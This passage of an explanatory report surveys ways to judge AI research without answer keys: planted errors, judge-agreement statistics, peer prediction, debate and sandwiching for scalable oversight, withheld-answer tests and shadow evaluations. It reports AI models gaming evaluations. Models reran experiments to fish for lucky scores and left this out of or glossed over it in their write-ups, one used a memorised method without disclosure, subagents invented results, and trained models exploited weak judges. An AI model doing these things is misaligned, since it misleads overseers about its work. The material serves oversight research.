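The estimates are just as sensitive with real figures. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per published paper. If 83% of those flags are right, it found about 3.9 genuine mistakes per paper. The checker caught 60% of the errors they planted. If it catches genuine mistakes at the same rate, a paper contains about 6.5, of which it misses 2.6. If it catches them half as often, a paper contains about 13 and it misses about nine. The evidence supports only what Bianchi and colleagues claim, that their count is a conservative lower estimate.

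The harder case is likely in work that has already passed a check. In the earlier example, reviewers who catch 90% of conspicuous flaws and 10% of subtle ones approved 300 plans, of which 100 were still flawed, ten conspicuously and 90 subtly. If a second panel with the same abilities reviewed the approved plans, it would find about nine flaws of each kind, or 18 in all. In a planted-error test with equal numbers of the two kinds, this panel would catch 50%, so the laboratory would estimate that the plans contained 36 flaws, when they actually contain 100.

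Litvak suggests doing the calculation separately for each kind of error. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some kind, the total number of genuine errors of that kind is estimated as ten times the number they find. This gives the right totals in the example, where nine conspicuous flaws found at a 90% catch rate imply ten, and nine subtle ones found at 10% imply 90. But the method requires someone to have thought of both kinds, and it assumes that errors within a kind are equally hard to find. It also fails for any kind of error that no reviewer catches, because a catch rate of zero gives no way to estimate the total. Litvak acknowledges that his own test contained such errors.

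Estimating how much the number of mistakes has changed over time requires only that the checker's catch rate and precision stay constant, even if their values are unknown. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. If its catch rate and precision were the same in both years, mistakes per paper increased by 55%. A laboratory could therefore use planted errors mainly to check that its judge's catch rate has not changed from one model to the next. But a new model may make different kinds of mistakes, and errors planted to imitate the old model's mistakes would not show that the judge catches a smaller share of the new ones.

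The judge must also behave the same way in the test as in ordinary use, which is one reason to hide tasks with known answers among its real ones.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Planting errors takes work and knowledge of what can go wrong. Statisticians can estimate the accuracy of several judges from their verdicts alone. The standard reference is *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which uses the example of anaesthetists assessing the same patients.

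The simplest version has three judges who give a yes-or-no verdict on each item, such as whether a plan is sound. Half of the items are sound, each judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed items, and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The algebra is easier if a judge's skill is written as a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. The equation then becomes:

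2 × agreement − 1 = a₁a₂

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of the items, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%. The products of their skills are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's skill:

a_A² = 0.48 × 0.40/0.30 = 0.64

So A's skill is 0.8, B's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, and C's is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. These correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%, and we can calculate them without knowing which plans were sound.

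Dawid and Skene's method drops most of the simplifications. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each judge's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This allows for unequal numbers of sound and flawed items, and for judges who are better at recognising sound work than flawed work.

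Two judges are not enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. Even with three, the equations have a second solution. The agreement rates above would be the same if the judges were right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time, so anyone using the method has to assume that the judges are better than chance. That assumption is safe for most work, but it may not be on hard-to-supervise tasks, where judgement is systematically wrong. The method would then assign high accuracies to judges who are usually wrong.

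The more common problem is that judges' errors are not independent. Suppose three AI judges are each right 70% of the time. The table shows the results the method would give if some of them tended to make the same errors.

| Judges' errors | Agreement (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Estimated accuracy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 58%, 58%, 58% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| All correlated at 0.5 | 79%, 79%, 79% | 88%, 88%, 88% |
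| Only A's and B's correlated at 0.5 | 79%, 58%, 58% | 88%, 88%, 61% |

In the second row, the judges' shared mistakes make them look more accurate than they are. The third row is worse for a laboratory that wants to combine the verdicts. C is as accurate as A and B, and only C's errors are independent, but the method rates C lowest because it disagrees with the other two. The method would therefore let A and B outvote C. If A and B are two versions of one AI model and C is a person, the laboratory would conclude that it should disregard the person's verdicts.

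More judges help only partly. Four judges give six agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, so some patterns of correlated errors will produce rates that no four accuracies could explain if errors were independent. But if all four judges share errors to the same degree, the rates will fit and every estimated accuracy will be too high.

Testers who plant errors know which ones each judge missed, which agreement rates can't show. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them, but seven of his 100 did. Several of the systems are versions of the same models, but the likelier explanation for most of the overlap is that some errors are harder than others for every system. The systems did differ in what they caught, and combining them raised the number caught from 71 to 93. A group of AI reviewers can therefore be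 well worth using even though their agreement is a poor guide to how much they have missed.

### Rewarding informative reports

Dawid and Skene's method takes the judges' verdicts as given. In related work, researchers have studied how to score judges so that they have a reason to report what they really find when nobody can check the answers. Paying judges for agreeing with one another fails because a judge can agree just as often without reading the plans. Suppose 80% of plans are sound, and an honest judge is right about 80% of the sound plans and 80% of the unsound ones. Two honest judges will agree 68% of the time. A lazy judge who approves everything will also agree with an honest one 68% of the time, because the honest judge calls 68% of plans sound.

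Peer prediction removes this advantage by rewarding a report for the information it carries about another judge's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their version requires the scorer to know in advance how judges' reports are related. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed one that doesn't. It takes how often two judges agree about the same item and subtracts how often their verdicts on different items match:

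score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

When the two honest judges review the same plan, they agree 68% of the time. When they review different plans, their verdicts still match 56% of the time, because both approve most plans. Their score is the difference, 0.12. The lazy judge's verdict matches the honest judge's 68% of the time whether or not they review the same plan, so its score is 0.

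Robertson and Koyejo (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They asked an AI judge about the relationship between responses, such as whether two of them carried information about the same source, instead of asking which was better. From its answers, they calculated how informative each system's responses were. A fabricated summary may read well, but it shares little with other summaries of the same document. The tests covered ten areas, from translation to peer review, and included systems that deliberately distorted or invented content. Ordinary AI judges sometimes preferred the invented content. Under attack, their scores separated faithful from manipulated responses about as well as chance, while the information-based scores ranked the faithful response higher roughly 70% to 77% of the time.

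That's encouraging because the same language model did both kinds of judging, so the gain came from asking it an easier question. But the score measures what responses have in common, which can be something other than accuracy. If every judge approved plans written in confident prose, their verdicts would predict one another well and they would all score highly. A judge that alone noticed the missing control experiments would score lower than it could have by agreeing with the rest.

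## Breaking a hard judgement into parts people can check

Planted errors and agreement rates help a laboratory measure a judge, but they don't improve the judge. If nobody can reliably grade a whole piece of research, the laboratory has to build the grade from parts that someone can grade. This is the aim of most scalable oversight, in which AI systems help a person evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. This is difficult because the AI systems may know more than the person does, and the person can't simply trust them.

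Suppose an AI system tests a model's honesty by asking it 1,000 factual questions in conversations where a lie would please the user. The model answers falsely only 20 times, and the system concludes that it is honest. A program can confirm the count, but the strength of the evidence for honesty also depends on whether the model knew the right answers, whether it recognised the test, and whether the conversations resemble ordinary use.

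### What the human judge decides

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one system, Alice, defends the experiment by claiming that the model never recognised the test, citing a search of its written reasoning for the word "test" that found nothing. The other, Bob, points to conversation 212, where the model wrote that the question looked like an evaluation. The judge only has to read conversation 212 to check whether Bob is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a dispute about a large code change narrows to which version of a library is in use. A judge can settle that without understanding the rest of the code.

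In ordinary reward modelling, people score a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the system trains to earn high predicted scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which helpers trained this way on narrow tasks help people score the next, more general system. One of its examples is an AI researcher whose papers people score with the help of an AI reviewer. For the honesty experiment, one helper could summarise the 1,000 conversations and another could list the questions that the model gets wrong even when it has no reason to lie. The human judge would check some of the helpers' work against the conversations, then use it to score the whole experiment.

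The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and it needs a complete list of what to evaluate. If no helper checks whether the conversations resemble ordinary use, training won't reward the research system for making them realistic. The 2018 proposal leaves open whether a helper's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next system.

AI-written critiques are the simplest of these methods. A critic might object that the model can't answer 600 of the 1,000 questions even when it has no reason to lie, so its answers to them are no evidence of honesty. The judge can easily check that number, but deciding whether the other 400 questions are enough still takes judgement.

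### Early debate experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. One copy of a model argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one over three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

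The study also tested consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. With an adviser, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This matters because training on human approval also selects for persuasiveness.

Much of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting a text the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A research reviewer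 is somewhere between a judge who can't see the evidence and one who can, since they may have access to all 1,000 conversations but no time to read them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the system to be overseen was 400 points stronger than the first trusted overseer, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

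Debate did best partly because the more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The figure for debate is less encouraging if the judge was choosing between two answers, because guessing would then be right half the time.

### Newer tests of critiques and debate

Debate has had mixed results in 2026 as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve coding or logic problems and a critic agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument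 made no measurable difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether it applies to fuzzier work. A laboratory would have trouble testing this, because it can't tell whether a critic is better than the judge without knowing which experiments are flawed.

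*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge scored it, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training without those answers.

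The lasting accuracy is probably more useful than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can see when accuracy peaks and training should stop. But the researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. They could confirm that the limit worked because they had the right answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the most research-like subject matter of that year's tests. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another argued for a false one. The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Some took part in other versions of the test, including consultancy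 and group discussion.

| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

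People improved, but they still chose the wrong one of two statements about four times in ten. Their confidence was some guide to their accuracy, since those who rated it at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time. Debate made some AI judges worse, which is a reason for caution about replacing the human judge with a cheaper model.

A debater's style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only manipulated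 debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also manipulated only one side at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether the effects would cancel if both debaters used the same tricks.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

A debater can also win by making an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose Alice divides the claim that the conversations resemble ordinary use into 300 technical claims about their wording and topics. At least one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob may know the conclusion is wrong and still lose, because he has to choose one claim to attack. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in practical tests of debate as early as 2020.

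Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is prover-estimator debate. Alice still divides the claim into parts, but Bob gives the probability that each part is true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until a human judge can settle it. If Alice can't locate the flaw in her own argument, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, so Bob wins.

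Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. The method therefore rejects a true conclusion if every available argument for it is unstable. That is a reasonable tradeoff in safety research, where wrongly accepting a claim is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one.

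*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) develops a simpler version, and its main example is an AI agent's social-science project. This version might apply to the honesty experiment as follows. Both sides agree that the questions were suitable if the model knew the answer in most of 99 sampled conversations, and Alice says that it did in 66. If her conclusion is false, the real number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are wrong. Bob has about a 26% chance of finding a wrong one with a random pick, and about a 95% chance with ten. If Alice had said 50, a single wrong claim could have overturned her conclusion, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. Under the simpler version, Bob wins if he shows that her conclusion depends on every claim being right.

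Each claim Bob picks may itself need dividing. If he had a one-in-four chance of picking a bad claim at each of three levels, he would reach a false one in about one debate in 64, so the laboratory would need about 190 debates for a 95% chance of catching Alice. Li and colleagues proved that no other method can do fundamentally better on these problems if it uses human judgements only as answers to questions.

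*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to inspect only a tiny part of a debate to decide a complex question correctly. But such proofs treat human judgements as correct by definition. If a real judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of those 190 debates 85% of the time, so a single loss wouldn't prove that she had lied.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes in a related setting, where a person questions a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Users have to supply both rates, which nobody knows for fuzzy research.

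### Using experts as the answer key

Researchers can test an oversight method by having non-experts use it to get reliable work out of a model, without help from experts or their writings. Experts then grade the result. Cotra proposed this design, which is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors then check it.

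In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version in which people answered questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories that participants had no time to read in full. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than people without it. Only five people took part for each kind of question. The researchers also left out one person from each group who, without help, did better than the chatbot, and they used existing answer keys in place of experts.

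For the honesty experiment, a laboratory could ask biologists to use debate to judge 50 such experiments, then compare their verdicts with those of specialists in AI honesty. If the verdicts matched, the laboratory would know that debate can make up for the biologists' lack of training. But the laboratory wants to use debate on experiments that the specialists themselves misjudge. Bowman and colleagues hoped researchers would eventually trust a method enough to do without the experts, but all the evidence for the method would still come from cases where the experts, or an answer key, had been available.

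*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of open problems, makes the same point about scalable oversight in general. It is hard to verify that an oversight method works, because these methods are meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

Extending the results to harder work assumes that experts go wrong in roughly the way non-experts do, which is doubtful. Non-experts mostly lack knowledge that somebody else has and a debater can supply, whereas experts may share a false assumption. For example, a sandwiching test in 1880 with physics students as the non-experts and professors as the graders would have favoured a method that led the students to accept the aether.

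The choice of test questions makes this worse. Khan and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they used only questions that every annotator with enough time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This removed any question on which informed people disagree.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he only wants to evaluate AI research at the level of the best human experts, which should be easier than evaluating research far beyond them. He still doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the work divided into small tasks and AI systems debating the details. He suggests that AI systems could run many experiments on oversight methods, but concedes that such experiments are harder in fields like philosophy, where the truth is harder to establish.

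In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks researchers to develop a benchmark for research advice, which often has no single right answer. It also asks for evidence that scores on the benchmark don't simply rise with general progress from computing power and training on checkable tasks. The institute also wants a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win by obfuscation. Researchers could use these questions to test whether the newer forms of debate work in practice as well as in proofs.

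### Putting the parts back together

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods would work for safety research, even though one of them, Irving, helped invent debate. Their first objection is that some parts still require judgement. In the honesty experiment, a person can check what the model wrote in conversation 212, but someone also has to decide how far a result from artificial conversations applies to ordinary use. Experts may disagree about that no matter how the debaters divide the question.

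Defenders reply that the parts can be hard to judge, as long as they are easier to judge correctly than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues accept this as far as it goes. Suppose people judge whole experiments correctly 60% of the time. An experiment is sound only if five claims about it are all true, and people judge each claim correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If they accept an experiment only when all five claims pass, they will accept 59% of sound experiments, down from 60%, but catch 93% of those with one false claim, up from 60%.

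That gain depends on where the flaw is. Suppose the false claim is that the conversations resemble ordinary use, and people detect false claims of this kind only 30% of the time. The judge will then catch 54% of the flawed experiments, which is worse than before. Breaking up the judgement therefore works only if every important part is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research.

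Their other objection is about recombining the parts. In most forms of debate, the conclusion follows by simple logic once the judge has settled the parts. In a safety assessment, each part has only some probability of being true, and the parts may be wrong together, like the ten studies that assumed the same theory. When five claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 50% to 90% depending on how they are related.

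Using AI judges to check the parts adds another source of correlation between them. Yang and colleagues found that errors by copies of the same AI judge had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one test, and that combining different model families did not make the errors independent. Prover-estimator debate addresses some of the uncertainty by rejecting arguments that depend on small changes in probability. But Bowkis and colleagues say no existing method satisfactorily handles correlations between the parts.

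### Training on checkable tasks instead

The other option is to train an AI system on tasks that people or programs can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Developers already do this to some extent, and some expect that training on a wider range of checkable tasks will eventually produce generally good judgement. The quality of AI writing is only weak evidence for this, because people judge writing well enough to train models on it directly.

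A training task closer to judging new experiments, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, may work better because the system could learn what makes models lie. The laboratory can measure how well the system predicts those results. But someone would still have to grade the system's judgement of new experiments to find out whether that judgement has also improved, and the laboratory turned to this kind of training because nobody could grade that judgement reliably.

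One of the two solutions Bowkis and colleagues see is to understand how training generalises well enough to predict when a skill will carry over. Carlsmith suggests looking for evidence in how models behave across many tasks and in their internal workings. Researchers could, for example, train models on easy checkable tasks, test them on harder checkable ones, and look for patterns. Those patterns would be real evidence, but applying them to research that nobody can check means extending them beyond every tested case.

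Laboratories can also get better at evaluating the hard task directly, for example through scalable oversight methods such as debate. A laboratory could train its system on checkable tasks and use debate only on a sample of real research, to see whether the skill has carried over. This may take fewer resources than using debate throughout training, but the laboratory's confidence in its system would then depend on debate, which researchers have tested only on questions with known answers. They could test it better on questions that are as hard to judge as real research but already have answers, such as those in completed studies that the AI system hasn't seen.

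## Research questions whose answers are known but withheld

Completed studies can provide the ground truth that ordinary research lacks, as long as the AI system hasn't seen them. In a withheld-answer task, assessors pick a real research question that people have already answered, give the AI system only the question, and compare its work with theirs. However, the model may have learned the answer in training or may find it online while working. An unpublished answer largely avoids both problems. A published answer can still work if it was published after the model's training cutoff and the model has no internet access.

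How much a withheld answer helps with grading depends on the question. If the question is which of two methods scored higher, a program can grade the system's answer. If the answer is a proof, an expert still has to read the system's proof, which may be valid even if it is quite different from the withheld one. If the answer is a whole research paper, comparing it with the system's paper still takes judgement, but the judges have at least worked on the question themselves.

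### Predicting which idea worked

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test of the first kind. A model reads two research ideas, such as two methods for getting a language model to break its safety rules, and predicts which did better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers. Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas, with an agent that looks up related papers. They tested it on 1,585 other pairs, checked by people, from after the base model's training data ended. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of human experts.

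This kind of test measures how well a judge can pick the better of two research plans, the skill that a laboratory with 400 untried experiment plans most needs. Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for an idea were a poor guide to their scores for the finished project. A judge with 64.4% accuracy would still pick the worse plan more than a third of the time. But automatic marking makes large tests practical. With 1,585 independent pairs, an accuracy of about 64% has a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate change in the judge's accuracy.

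Pairs of ideas taken from conference papers are biased, however, because researchers mostly publish methods that beat earlier ones. A model might do well just by recognising which idea was the paper's own. The researchers who built the system tested whether it relied on superficial features such as an idea's complexity, and concluded that it didn't. They also tested it on unpublished ideas, some from an AI agent, which is a better safeguard.

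*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to much smaller models, using pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards, to shortlist ideas before they are implemented. Leaderboards easily provide many pairs, but a new model's training data may include them. Even a model that predicts benchmark winners perfectly may be unable to judge whether the benchmark was worth running.

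### Matching a recent invention

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether models can invent something as well as people recently did. The research group Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI training, and no internet access. Their task was to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then expressed each result as a share of SDPO's improvement:

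share = (new method's score − existing method's score)/(SDPO's score − existing method's score)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and it also raised its score in ways outside the task. Comparing scores after similar training times, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, reduced the share to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

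Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their own study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits were active in Epoch AI's test, they may explain part of the model's failure there. A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or its developer has restricted it.

Both models' write-ups were misleading. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. On average, the best of five runs of a useless method will score about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also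 described at length new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

The assessors knew about SDPO, so they could judge the results against it, but they still had to read the transcripts and check the results to discover the reruns. A laboratory that relied on the write-ups would have believed both models had succeeded.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished. The training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper, and both models had apparently memorised some of its details. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Neither model matched the original result. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5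 the text of the paper, and it didn't match the result either.

These runs are a useful control. If a model can't reproduce a method even when given its description, its failure to invent that method comes partly from running experiments badly, as Owen and Bye conclude. The runs also show how contamination would distort a comparison between models. Anyone who didn't know that Astra had seen the answer would have mistaken its higher score for greater inventiveness.

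Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't remove what it has already learned. The AI company Prime Intellect blocked internet access in an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, partly because agents in its earlier runs might have focused too much on other people's submissions. The newer models differed greatly in how well they chose and ran experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled ones in the literature.

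### Unpublished proofs

Mathematicians regularly prove small results long before they publish them. In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians and computer scientists (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posted ten questions from their own research as a test of AI systems. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less and had never put it online or mentioned it in a talk. They uploaded the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, but nobody formally graded the attempts.

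A second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) themselves ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built on public models. Each system had up to 24 hours to solve ten new problems without help. They produced 39 solutions, because one system produced no solution to one problem for technical reasons. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, and about 30 specialists graded the solutions, with at least two referees for each.

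For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it needed at most minor revisions. For two others, the best attempt had a possibly workable approach but needed substantial repair. No system made real progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. Developers have released stronger models since the test in June 2026, so that failure is weak evidence about current systems.

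Valid solutions often differed from the human ones. The AI systems found new arguments on three problems, one of which, in probability theory, impressed the referees. A grader who looked for resemblance to the reference would have marked that solution down. A specialist can check an unfamiliar proof on its own terms, but when an experiment plan differs from the human one, the grader has to make the judgement that the reference was supposed to replace.

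On another problem, the exact answer was secret, but three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published online for a similar question. Several solutions borrowed the author's wording and labels without citing the paper. The referees also noticed that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skim the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A grader who has already solved the problem knows which step is hard and can check it first.

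The figure of seven out of ten counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it, so it can overstate how well any single system did. The selection of problems has the opposite effect, because the contributors had already tried their candidate problems on several leading models similar to these systems, and those models solved none of the ten that went into the test.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as an independent assessment. Contributors to the second batch agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026, which supports that description. But the project has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

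### Shadow evaluations

A whole research project has no score to beat or proof to check, so Kirgis and colleagues relied on people who had already done the project. In their "shadow evaluation", an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They ran this on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that reads tables have changed in character. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model credit, rented GPUs and full web access. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model work as an agent. The assessors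 intervened three times, to fix a software bug, to add the sixth day and to ask for a more readable draft.

| Criterion | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU experiments, and the graders were impressed by the literature reviews. They also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, which suggests the problems arose later in the project. An ordinary reviewer, who sees only the finished paper, couldn't have made that comparison.

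Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five failures. The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires. They tested ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. They were uncreative when a design ran into trouble, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The third failure was that the agents rarely backtracked from dead ends. The agent working on changed data rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it tried no others and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

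The agents also managed their resources badly. Each left more than half of its model credit unspent, and the personas agent settled on a method after five hours of exploration, though it had planned 42. Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the changed-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol running on Codex, OpenAI's agent software, to check whether the model or the software had caused the failures. Most of them recurred. Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. But it did find a dataset that had really changed, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

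This study was the audit mentioned earlier. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to support a better story. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught all five. Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was close to reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), but the study counted behavior as reward hacking only if it deceived the reviewer.

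Epoch AI found less honest behaviour than the shadow evaluation did, although both included GPT-5.6 Sol. In the shadow evaluation, Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch AI's test, it fished for a better score and left this out of its write-up. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Epoch AI set a number to beat, so a negative result counted as failure, whereas a research paper can respectably report one. With so few runs this explanation is only a guess, but it suggests that a laboratory shouldn't assume a model that is honest on one kind of research will be honest on another.

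### A reviewer that never said yes

During the shadow evaluations, the agents could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the objections that the human graders later did, such as the hand-picked personality traits.

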